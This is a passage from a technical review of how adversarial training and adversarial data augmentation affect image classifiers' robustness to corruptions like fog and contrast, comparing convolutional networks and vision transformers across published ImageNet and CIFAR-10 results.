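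Like the ResNet-50 scores above, these scores are percentages of AlexNet's error rate, not of all images. A score can therefore be low partly because AlexNet does especially badly on that corruption. Suppose, for illustration, that AlexNet misclassified 80% of contrast images and 60% of JPEG-compressed ones. FAN-B-Hybrid's scores of 34 and 52 would then mean raw errors of 27% and 31%, a much smaller gap than the one between the scores.

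Comparing two networks on the same corruption avoids this problem, because dividing one score by the other cancels AlexNet's error. The table compares FAN-B-Hybrid with the ordinary ResNet-50 from the AugMix paper.

| | ResNet-50 score | FAN-B-Hybrid score | FAN-B-Hybrid's errors as a share of ResNet-50's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 79 | 34 | 43% |
| Fog | 75 | 37 | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 40 | 51% |
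| Brightness | 65 | 37 | 57% |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 62 | 68% |
| Glass blur | 90 | 64 | 71% |

Of all 15 corruptions, contrast has the largest relative improvement and glass blur the smallest. FAN-B-Hybrid makes 48% as many errors on contrast and 56% as many on fog as the stronger ordinary ResNet-50 from the benchmark paper, so the improvement doesn't depend on a weak baseline. But the two kinds of network differ in size, training and augmentation as well as architecture, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Contrast changes during training could explain the low error on contrast, and many standard transformer recipes include them through RandAugment.

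Guo and colleagues also changed the attention mechanism. They found that transformers often rely on a few patches, and that noise changes which ones. They added a pooling step that lets neighbouring patches contribute and a loss term that makes the patches' attention patterns more varied. The two changes lowered the Gaussian noise score from 40 to 34, but only lowered fog from 37 to 35 and contrast from 34 to 33 (lower is better). Accuracy under a five-step attack also rose from 30.5% to 32.2% without adversarial training.

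### Which design and training choices matter

Transformers are not automatically better on corruptions than convolutional networks. The supplement by Guo and colleagues lists the following results for ImageNet models.

| | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | convolutional | 75.8 | 60.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 83.8 | 46.8 |
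| PVT-Large | transformer | 81.7 | 59.8 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 83.4 | 54.4 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 82.0 | 48.5 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 |

ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, almost matches FAN-B-Hybrid on mCE and beats the three pure transformers. PVT-Large has about the same mCE as a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, an augmentation method, although its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. Swin-B has higher clean accuracy than DeiT-B but a clearly worse mCE. These averages don't show how each design does on fog or contrast, but they make it unlikely that attention alone explains the improvement.

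*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that vision transformers pretrained on enough data were generally at least as robust to altered inputs as comparable ResNets. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared vision transformers with large convolutional networks on six robustness datasets. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, a transformer scored 28.1%, 4.3 times the accuracy of a comparable convolutional network. They also measured the transformer's sensitivity to different spatial frequencies and counted the result among the properties that explain its robustness. The transformers they studied had ordinary training, so their analysis provides a baseline for adversarially trained transformers but doesn't show how adversarial training would change the results.

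### Simulated and real fog on road scenes

Guo and colleagues also tested fog on a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. On the Cityscapes dataset, FAN-B-Hybrid scores 82.3 on clean images, 78.4 with simulated fog and 76.1 with reduced contrast. DeepLabv3+, an older system built on a ResNet-50, drops from 76.6 on clean images to 55.9 with fog and 54.7 with reduced contrast. The newer model loses about four points in simulated fog, compared with 21 for the older one.

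Photographs taken in real fog are much harder than simulated fog. On ACDC, a dataset of streets in bad weather, FAN-B-Hybrid scores 64.0 in fog, about 18 points below its score on clean Cityscapes images. Some of this gap must come from other differences between the two datasets. Even so, a small drop in score in simulated fog is weak evidence that a model performs well in real fog.

### Training data and model size in 36 models

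In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with colour changes, semi-transparent geometric masks, new backgrounds and the ImageNet-C corruptions, and used artistic versions of ImageNet objects. They describe all of these as attacks, but none searches for the most damaging alteration within a small limit on how much the pixels can change.

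Their measure is the failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For ImageNet-C they approximate it as one minus the share of clean accuracy retained. On average over the six kinds of change, the failure rate falls by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually have more training data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

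$$\text{failure rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

At a fixed model size, a tenfold increase in data lowers the failure rate by less than half a point. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about two points, compared with 13 in the fit that ignores model size. Most of the apparent benefit of more data is therefore associated with larger models. The models also differ in architecture, data quality and training method, so neither fit isolates a cause. Two of the six categories are geometric masks, and the formula is weak evidence about fog.

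The effect of size is clearer in the DINOv2 models, because all four learned from the same 142 million images, without labels. From the smallest model to the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters, the failure rate falls from 28.3% to 9.6% on ImageNet-C and from 2.1% to 0.8% under random contrast changes.

Over all 36 models, the contrast results follow scale poorly:

| | Training images (millions) | Parameters (millions) | Failure rate, contrast changes (%) | Failure rate, ImageNet-C (%) |
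|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 26 | 2.8 | 39.3 |
| Swin-L | 1.2 | 197 | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 | 88 | 6.6 | 25.1 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 | 1,140 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP data | 2,500 | 428 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN data | 2,000 | 428 | 3.1 | 22.0 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 22,000 | 203 | 6.5 | 37.5 |

The ResNet-50 has a lower failure rate on contrast changes than 22 of the other 35 models, although it has the third-highest failure rate on ImageNet-C. Its clean accuracy is 80.0%, about four points above the usual figure for this network, so it was probably trained with a newer recipe that uses stronger augmentation. The two CLIP models, which learned to match images with captions, have the same architecture and similar amounts of data, but the one trained on DFN, a filtered dataset, fails less often on contrast changes. Training details and data quality can evidently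 matter more for contrast than the number of images.

This contrast test is also milder than the benchmark's. It multiplies every pixel value by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, so half the images become brighter. Only about one image in six gets a factor below 0.4, the mildest contrast setting in ImageNet-C. The test also changes brightness as well as contrast, because it scales values towards black rather than towards the image mean. Zimmerli and colleagues report ImageNet-C results by severity, averaged over 19 corruptions, so their figures can't show whether scale helps on fog.

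They also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with geometric masks. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks don't depend on the network, so it is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training against Lp-bounded attacks. The fine-tuned networks did well on new mask shapes. With masks of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, all three had failure rates below 16%, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. They did worse on mask colours not used in training. As with Mintun's results, the benefit was limited to changes similar to those in training.

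### How a higher baseline changes the measured penalty

The contrast penalty already depended on which ordinary 2019 network was the baseline, and training the baseline with augmentation changes it further. The next table compares the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, from Yin and colleagues, with different baselines.

| Penalty (points) | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, against ordinary training | 17.3 | 5.3 |
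| Raw, against AutoAugment | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Excess, against ordinary training | 8.3 | −3.8 |
| Excess, against AutoAugment | 12.3 | 8.6 |

The excess penalty on contrast changes from a gain of about four points to a loss of almost nine. The second comparison isn't matched, because only one of the networks was trained with AutoAugment. If adding AutoAugment to adversarial training also raised accuracy on contrast, much of the apparent penalty would disappear.

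There is a limit to this effect. The excess penalty can be rewritten as the difference between two drops from clean accuracy:

$$(T_0 - T_k) - (S_0 - S_k)$$

$T_0$ and $T_k$ are the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images and on corruption $k$, and $S_0$ and $S_k$ are the ordinary network's. As augmentation brings the ordinary network's drop, $S_0 - S_k$, toward zero, the excess penalty approaches the adversarially trained network's own drop, $T_0 - T_k$, which in this example is 14.6 points on fog and 10.3 on contrast. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment already brings the ordinary network's drop close to zero, but on ImageNet accuracy still falls by about 12 points on fog and 21 on contrast.

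An outdated baseline causes the opposite error by hiding the accuracy lost to adversarial training. If an adversarially trained ImageNet model with AutoAugment scored 60% on fog (a hypothetical figure), it would be almost three points better than the ordinary ResNet-50, at 57.2%, but about five points worse than the same network with AutoAugment and no adversarial training. Similarly, a robust transformer can beat every ordinary network from 2019 on fog and contrast and still be less accurate than it would have been without adversarial training.

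## Adversarial examples used as augmentation for large models (2020 to 2026)

Adversarial examples can also serve as a form of data augmentation. In adversarial augmentation, a network trains on clean and adversarial images together, and the aim is higher accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images, not resistance to attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

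The first term is the ordinary loss, the second is the loss from adversarial training, and λ sets the balance between them.

Including clean images in adversarial training makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, on adversarial images alone, and its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. When they trained the much larger EfficientNet-B7 on both clean and adversarial images, its accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 85.1% compared with 84.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on both still lost 3.2 points, so adding clean images doesn't always prevent the loss.

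### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

Xie and colleagues blame the remaining loss on batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each internal value z:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the current batch of images. Adversarial images produce different internal values from clean ones, so the μ and σ of a mixed batch suit neither kind of image.

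AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, main and auxiliary. It uses the auxiliary set to generate adversarial images from each batch, then passes the clean images through the main set and the adversarial images through the auxiliary set. Both losses update the shared weights. AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training, so every test image, corrupted or not, passes through the layers used for clean images in training.

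AdvProp lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C by 2.1 to 7.0 points for all eight EfficientNets that Xie and colleagues tested. For the largest, EfficientNet-B7, mCE fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Mixing clean and adversarial images without separate normalisation layers lowered it to 56.0, so about half of the gain came from the adversarial images and half from the separate layers. All these networks also trained with AutoAugment, so stronger augmentation doesn't explain the difference. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 and found gains of 0.8 points on clean images and 6.5 on ImageNet-C.

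Unlike AdvProp, conventional adversarial training usually makes a ResNet-50 less accurate on corrupted images. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested publicly released ResNet-50 networks trained with different budgets. The mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 with ordinary training to 78.3 at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and 85.1 at 4/255. Only very small L2 budgets lowered it, by less than 1.5 points. Xie and colleagues also used 4/255 as their default when comparing AdvProp with other training methods, so the size of the pixel changes can't account for the different outcomes.

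### Perturbations at several scales

Vision transformers don't use batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not carry over to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. An adversary that can make large changes to individual pixels may destroy the object in the picture. Brightening a photograph also changes its pixels a lot, but it leaves the object recognisable. Their method, PyramidAT, therefore allows large changes only when whole squares of pixels change together:

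$$x^{a} = C_1\Big(\tilde{x} + \sum_{s \in \{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\, C_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a training image after ordinary augmentation, and $\delta_s$ is a pattern with one value per colour channel in each s × s pixel square. $C_\varepsilon$ limits each value to between −6/255 and 6/255, $m_s$ multiplies the result, and $C_1$ keeps the final image within the valid pixel range.

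| Square size s (pixels) | Multiplier $m_s$ | Largest change | Squares across a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 120/255 | 7 |
| 16 | 10 | 60/255 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 6/255 | 224 |

The coarsest layer can change a pixel by 47% of the brightness range, about as much as the strongest ImageNet-C contrast setting changes a pixel that starts half the range from the mean. Because this layer is seven squares across, it can also represent waves of up to about three and a half cycles per image, which covers the coarse patterns that dominate fog. The pyramid adversary can therefore make changes of roughly the same size and scale as the benchmark's fog and contrast corruptions, which an adversary with a budget of 4/255 can't do.

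Herrmann and colleagues compared PyramidAT with PixelAT, which changes each pixel separately by up to 4/255. Both attacks alter the image over several steps to push the model's prediction towards a randomly chosen label. When the attack instead maximised the loss on the true label, the transformer learned to infer that label from the perturbation and classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

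### Matched dropout

Transformers usually train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Both make the network less dependent on any one part. In adversarial training, researchers have usually turned them off while generating the adversarial images and training on them.

When dropout is applied only to the clean images in the training mix, they update a random part of the network, while the adversarial images update all of it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that because the whole network is active at test time, the adversarial images influence the final model more, which reduces clean accuracy. Their solution, matched dropout, drops the same units and layers when processing the clean image, generating the attack and training on the adversarial image.

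They tested it on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The networks in each part of the table below have the same architecture, data and ordinary augmentation, including RandAugment. "Random" means perturbations of the same form, chosen at random instead of by an attack.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ImageNet** | | |
| Ordinary training | 79.9 | 52.5 |
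| Random pixel changes | 79.7 | 52.8 |
| Random pyramid changes | 80.1 | 52.5 |
| PixelAT | 80.4 | 47.7 |
| PyramidAT | 81.7 | 45.0 |
| PixelAT without matched dropout | 79.4 | 51.5 |
| PyramidAT without matched dropout | 79.4 | 54.7 |
| **Pretrained on ImageNet-21K** | | |
| Ordinary training | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| PixelAT | 84.8 | 43.3 |
| PyramidAT | 85.4 | 40.9 |

Without matched dropout, PixelAT keeps only one of its nearly five points of improvement in mCE, and PyramidAT is worse than ordinary training. So a detail of the training procedure can determine whether adversarial examples help or hurt on corrupted images. But without matched dropout, both methods do better on ImageNet-Rendition, a set of drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the objects.

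Random changes had almost no effect on mCE, so the benefit depends on aiming the perturbations at the network's weaknesses. Longer training doesn't explain the benefit either, since Herrmann and colleagues found that it did not improve the ordinary ViT-B/16.

Some of the improvement comes from the model being more accurate overall. PyramidAT reduced the clean error rate by 9% in relative terms and mCE by 14%. PixelAT reduced clean error by only 2.5% but mCE by 9%, so a larger share of its benefit is specific to corrupted images.

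ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. In that experiment, only the pretraining included adversarial images. The transformers then trained on clean ImageNet images at a higher resolution. The gains remained after this second stage but were somewhat smaller.

In a further comparison, changing only single pixels lowered mCE by 4.8 points, and changing only 16 × 16 squares lowered it by 2.2. Using both kinds of change lowered it by 7.2, close to the sum of the two. This may be because fine and coarse perturbations protect against different corruptions, but mCE can't confirm that because it averages over all corruptions.

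Augmenting with adversarial examples takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduced this computation by learning one adversarial pyramid pattern for the entire dataset and updating it with gradients that training already computes. On ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, training took 26.6 hours with this method, 88.9 hours with a five-step PyramidAT attack on each image, and 12.7 hours with ordinary training.

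The shared pattern lowered their ImageNet-C error score from 42.2 to 41.0, or to 40.4 with a larger budget, while the five-step attack lowered it to 38.8. These scores are probably on a different scale from those of Herrmann and colleagues, whose ordinary transformer has the same clean accuracy but an mCE of 52.5. The shared pattern was a much weaker attack than the five-step one, yet it raised clean accuracy slightly more. A gain on clean images therefore doesn't require a strong attack, although the stronger attack helped more on corrupted ones. When Chiang and colleagues removed the clean images from the loss, clean accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training.

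### Filtered noise on ViT-B/16

Herrmann and colleagues repeated Yin and colleagues' filtered-noise test on their transformers, adding equally strong low-frequency or high-frequency noise to the ImageNet validation images.

Herrmann and colleagues report that both adversarial variants were generally more robust than the ordinary transformer, and that PyramidAT was more robust than PixelAT to low-frequency noise. They do not describe the advantage over the ordinary model as universal, and it may not extend to the few lowest frequencies, where the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2019 was weak.

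"Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance" compares the spectra of the perturbations. The pixel attacks were concentrated at lower frequencies, and the pyramid attacks even more so. The PyramidAT model trained on large, coarse perturbations, so its advantage on coarse noise is unsurprising. The PixelAT result is more informative, because its adversary could make only small changes.

These results weaken the Fourier account's first claim, that training on adversarial examples makes a network more vulnerable to coarse changes. At least in this setting, a model can become more robust to fine noise without becoming generally less robust to coarse noise. But the transformers differ from the 2019 network in architecture, dataset, augmentation and use of clean images, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

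The test also doesn't show that the transformers do better in fog. In Yin and colleagues' fog-noise experiment, a network became less sensitive to coarse noise but still got worse on fog. Only accuracy on fog and contrast can show whether the penalty is gone.

### Fog and contrast scores

Xie and colleagues, Herrmann and colleagues in their main paper, and Chiang and colleagues in their paper and its appendix report only averages for ImageNet-C. These averages could hide a substantial loss on fog and contrast. For example, PixelAT lowered mCE, which averages over 15 corruptions, by 4.8 points. The result would have been the same if fog and contrast had each become 10 points worse and the other 13 corruptions had improved by an average of 7.1 points.

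There is reason to suspect such a loss with AdvProp, because Kireev and colleagues found one on contrast, though not on fog, in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They used a small network and small images, so the result may not apply to the EfficientNets.

Mao and colleagues do report fog and contrast separately for their own method, discrete adversarial training. It relies on a VQGAN, an image-compression network that represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed codebook and then rebuilds the picture from them. Writing Q for this whole process, the training image is

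$$x_{\text{adv}} = Q\big(x + \alpha\,\nabla L(Q(x), y)\big)$$

The method first rebuilds the image and computes the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that would most increase the classifier's loss. It adds a small multiple of this gradient (α = 0.1) to the original image, then rebuilds the result. This alters about 3.8% of the codes, so parts of the picture become slightly different but still look realistic. The method sets no Lp limit on the change. In the basic algorithm, the classifier trains only on these altered images, unlike in AdvProp and PyramidAT. Clean accuracy does not suffer, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the altered images' close resemblance to ordinary ones.

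The next table gives their results for ViT-B/16, which also trained with strong ordinary augmentation.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Discrete adversarial training | Gain (points) | Share of clean accuracy retained, ordinary / discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.9 | 81.5 | 1.6 | |
| Gaussian noise | 61.9 | 71.3 | 9.4 | 77% / 88% |
| Fog | 61.6 | 69.6 | 8.0 | 77% / 85% |
| Contrast | 60.2 | 71.7 | 11.5 | 75% / 88% |
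| Defocus blur | 47.9 | 55.1 | 7.2 | 60% / 68% |
| Brightness | 74.8 | 78.2 | 3.4 | 94% / 96% |
| Pixelation | 65.9 | 67.7 | 1.8 | 82% / 83% |

This pair shows no fog or contrast penalty under any of the three measures. Accuracy on contrast rose about as much as the average for the three kinds of noise (11.2 points), and accuracy on fog rose more than the average for the four kinds of blur (6.9 points). The Fourier account predicts larger gains on high-frequency corruptions than on low-frequency ones, but these figures don't show that pattern.

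Discrete adversarial training had a different result on a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.5%, and accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 29.2% to 33.0%, but Mao and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 41.5% on fog and 36.5% on contrast. Since clean accuracy rose, it can't explain these losses. Mean corruption error (mCE) still improved, from 76.7 to 74.2, so the average hid the losses on fog and contrast.

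The ResNet-50 therefore shows the 2019 pattern on full-size photographs, and the transformer doesn't. Mao and colleagues conclude that their method works better on transformers. Architecture may explain the difference, but the transformer also trained with much stronger augmentation than this ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with their method and two strong augmentation methods. Its mCE improved from 53.6 to 50.8, but they don't report its accuracy on fog or contrast.

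The adversary may also contribute less than the method's name implies. When Mao and colleagues replaced 3.8% of the codes at random, the ResNet-50's mCE fell to 74.7, most of the way to the adversarial result of 74.2. They don't report this control for the transformer, so it is unknown how much the adversary contributed to its fog and contrast gains.

Discrete adversarial training is also an imperfect test of the Fourier account, which concerns small changes to individual pixels. Mao and colleagues found less high-frequency content in its perturbations than in ordinary adversarial ones, so it may do less to reduce a network's reliance on fine detail. The ViT-B/16 result is good evidence that adversarial augmentation can help on noise, fog and contrast together, but much weaker evidence about how Lp adversarial training affects the same transformer.

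### Resistance to attack

None of these papers shows that its models resist strong Lp attacks. Herrmann and colleagues state that resistance to attack is not their concern. Mao and colleagues found that their method raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under a one-step attack from 44.3% to 51.8%, but one step is a weak test. They also found improvements under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, with perturbations of up to 1/255, a quarter of the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

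The models that gained on ImageNet-C may therefore have given up little or nothing to become robust to attacks. A transformer that must withstand attacks at 4/255 is harder to train and could still lose accuracy on fog and contrast. The term "adversarial" is also used loosely. For example, a 2026 paper on "adversarial fine-tuning" trains vision transformers on blur and noise, not on Lp attacks.

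## Adversarially robust transformers tested one corruption at a time (2022 to 2026)

Transformers trained to resist attacks at 4/255 can lose about half their accuracy on low-contrast pictures. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested ordinary and robust ImageNet classifiers separately on 17 sets of altered pictures. Adversarial training lowered a small transformer's accuracy on the contrast set from 98.9% to 47.6%, and a ResNet-50's from 83.6% to 29.3%. The Fourier account predicts this loss on contrast, but it also predicts a gain on noise, and accuracy on noisy pictures fell too.

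### The models and the test pictures

The robust transformers are three sizes of XCiT, an architecture whose attention compares feature channels instead of image patches. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained them for *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Gavrikov and colleagues compared them with one ordinarily trained XCiT, the small S12. They also tested ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the wider WideResNet-50-2). All the models were trained only on ImageNet.

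Geirhos and colleagues had made the pictures for earlier comparisons between networks and people. The pictures show objects from 16 broad categories, such as dogs and elephants. Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore doesn't count as an error, and random guessing scores about 6%. Twelve of the 17 sets contain altered photographs, for example with reduced contrast, added noise, rotation or some frequencies filtered out. The other five, which include sketches and silhouettes, test shape and texture. Four to ten people also classified each set.

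Many of the alterations come in several strengths. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged accuracy over the strengths at which people scored above 20%, which leaves out pictures that hardly anyone can recognise. They don't report accuracy at each strength, so a score near 50% could mean mediocre accuracy at every strength, or near-perfect accuracy on mildly faded pictures and guessing on severely faded ones.

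The reported clean accuracies are only for classifying images into the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is harder than classifying them into 16 categories. The colour test, which removes colour from photographs and changes little else, is a better reference for how well each network handles those 16 categories.

### Accuracy at low contrast

Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent after ordinary training, then after adversarial training at 4/255. The two larger XCiTs were available only in robust versions.

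| | Parameters (millions) | Colour removed | Contrast | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.5 / 84.7 | 71.9 / 23.6 | 34.2 / 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 83.6 / 29.3 | 38.0 / 26.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 98.3 / 95.0 | 82.4 / 33.1 | 42.3 / 25.9 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 98.9 / 96.9 | 98.9 / 47.6 | 55.6 / 40.5 |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 | – / 97.3 | – / 48.3 | – / 41.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | – / 98.1 | – / 47.4 | – / 42.3 |
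| People | | 88.7 | 66.1 | 55.4 |

XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50 are about the same size, and adversarial training lowered their contrast scores by nearly the same amount, 51 and 54 points. A general loss of accuracy explains little of this drop, because their scores on the colour test fell by only two and six points. The next table uses the colour test in place of clean accuracy to calculate the excess penalty and the share of accuracy retained.

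| | Contrast, raw penalty | Contrast, excess penalty | Contrast, share retained, ordinary / robust | Noise, raw penalty | Noise, excess penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.3 | 37.5 | 75% / 28% | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 86% / 32% | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 84% / 35% | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| XCiT-S12 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 100% / 49% | 15.2 | 13.1 |

The choice of which clean-accuracy loss to subtract matters little for contrast. On the 1,000-class task, clean accuracy fell by 9.6 points for XCiT-S12 and 11.9 for ResNet-50. Subtracting these larger losses still leaves both networks with an excess penalty of more than 40 points. In 2019, it was unclear whether CIFAR-10 networks had any excess penalty on contrast.

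The robust transformer is still 18 points more accurate than the robust ResNet-50, so anyone who needs a robust model for low-contrast images would do better with the transformer. The gap was already 15 points before adversarial training. People scored 66.1% on this test, lower than all the ordinary networks but much higher than all the robust ones.

Size didn't help the robust transformers on contrast. XCiT-L12 scored marginally lower than XCiT-S12, despite having four times as many parameters, though it scored higher on noise, the colour test and several other sets. Among the robust convolutional networks, accuracy on contrast rose with size, from 23.6% to 33.1%. XCiT-L12 is small next to web-trained robust models such as AdvXL, so these results don't rule out a benefit at much larger scale.

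Gavrikov and colleagues also tested convolutional networks trained with an L2 budget of 3, which lowers clean accuracy about as much as an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The L2 networks scored 2.5 to 3.9 points higher on contrast than the L-infinity networks, but the penalty occurs under both norms.

### How well the pairs are matched

The ordinary and robust convolutional networks are reasonably good pairs because they come from a single release by Salman and colleagues. The XCiT-S12 models are less well matched. The ordinary one comes from a general library of pretrained models, while Debenedetti and colleagues trained the robust one without the heavy augmentation transformers usually receive. That augmentation often includes contrast changes, so its absence may account for some of the 51 points.

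ConvMixer-768-32, another network in the study, makes this more plausible. It splits the image into patches like a transformer but has no self-attention, and its ordinary version scored 98.0% on contrast, so attention isn't necessary for a near-perfect score. Its checkpoint comes from the same library as the ordinary XCiT, and a modern training recipe may explain both scores. If so, a robust XCiT trained with the same augmentation might lose less.

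Augmentation probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since the better-matched ResNet-50 pair lost just as much. But ResNet-50 is a different architecture, and a direct test would train an XCiT twice with the same augmentation, once adversarially and once normally. Each score also comes from a single trained network, so differences of a point or two, such as those among the three robust XCiTs, may be chance. But a gap of 50 points is far larger than the ten-point disagreement between the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of 2019.

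None of the 17 sets contains fog. A network that handles faded pictures badly will probably also handle fog badly, but the contrast scores can't measure that loss, because fog also adds a cloud pattern.

### Why accuracy on noise fell

In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by 15 to 24 points. In Gavrikov and colleagues' figures, it lowered accuracy on uniform noise by 12 to 16 points, and all four pairs have a positive excess penalty. Uniform noise follows a flat distribution instead of a bell curve, but it has the same even spectrum as Gaussian noise, so under the Fourier account, adversarial training should have raised accuracy.

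One possible explanation is that the noise set also tests low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast of the photographs to 30% before adding the noise, so that the noise would push fewer pixels past black or white. A network that gained on noise and lost on contrast could therefore show a net loss on this set, and the published averages don't separate the two effects.

An older ImageNet-C result supports this reading. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Saikia and colleagues' paper held up best on a set of corruptions that included noise, although its raw accuracy on noise still fell.

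XCiT may also have a weakness of its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark of how robust models behave on changed data, that a few CIFAR-10 models were unusually easy to attack once noise was added to the images. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT models had a milder form of this problem, as did some models trained with augmentations such as AutoAugment. These results measure resistance to attack, not accuracy on unattacked images, but they are a reason not to assume that every robust transformer would lose 15 points on noise.

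### Filtered pictures and the shift towards shape

Several of the other sets show whether adversarial training made these networks rely more on coarse structure. Low-pass pictures keep only coarse structure, while high-pass pictures keep only fine detail. The three eidolon sets, including "eidolon I", jumble local detail. Each cue-conflict picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the score is the share of answers that match the shape.

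| Accuracy (%), ordinary / robust | ResNet-50 | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass | 33.7 / 30.7 | 69.8 / 37.0 |
| Low-pass | 39.0 / 38.5 | 46.7 / 39.8 |
| Eidolon I | 49.1 / 64.3 | 55.1 / 66.5 |
| Cue conflict | 17.4 / 43.1 | 25.6 / 46.8 |

Both robust networks classify images by shape much more often than their ordinary counterparts and cope better with jumbled detail. This is good evidence that adversarial training shifts both the transformer and the convolutional network towards coarse structure, which is the first half of the Fourier account.

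The low-pass results fit less well with the idea that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse structure. Such networks should do better when only coarse structure is left, as the CIFAR-10 network of Krishnamachari and colleagues did. Here the robust ResNet-50 did no better than the ordinary one, and the robust XCiT did worse. The choice of norm had a small effect. L2 training raised the ResNet-50's low-pass score slightly, to 40.3%, and lowered its high-pass score to 26.2%.

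The transformer's loss of 33 points on high-pass pictures is weaker support for the Fourier account than it looks. Removing a photograph's coarse structure also removes most of its energy, so high-pass pictures are usually faint, and a network that ignores faint signals would fail on them too.

With adversarial training, XCiT-S12 lost 33 points on high-pass pictures and ResNet-50 lost three, yet their losses on contrast were nearly equal. If adversarial training hurt accuracy on contrast by making a network neglect fine detail, XCiT-S12 should have lost more on contrast too. This suggests that the loss on contrast has some other main cause, although the comparison covers only two networks, and ResNet-50 started with a low high-pass score and had less to lose.

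### Distance from the training spectrum

Gavrikov and colleagues propose a different explanation based on frequency. Small adversarial perturbations barely change an image's spectrum, so adversarial training trains the network on more images with the spectrum of ordinary photographs. They argue that this makes the network worse on images whose spectrum is far from that of photographs, whichever frequencies differ.

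The two explanations predict the same result for contrast but different results for noise. Under the Fourier account, whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the corruption's frequency. Under the distance explanation, a large change to the spectrum lowers accuracy at both low and high frequencies. Gavrikov and colleagues found large spectral differences at high frequencies for noise, low-pass and high-pass images, and at the lowest frequencies for contrast and rotation. L-infinity training lowered accuracy on all five sets in every pair. Gavrikov and colleagues add that the loss seems especially large when the difference is at low frequencies, as with contrast.

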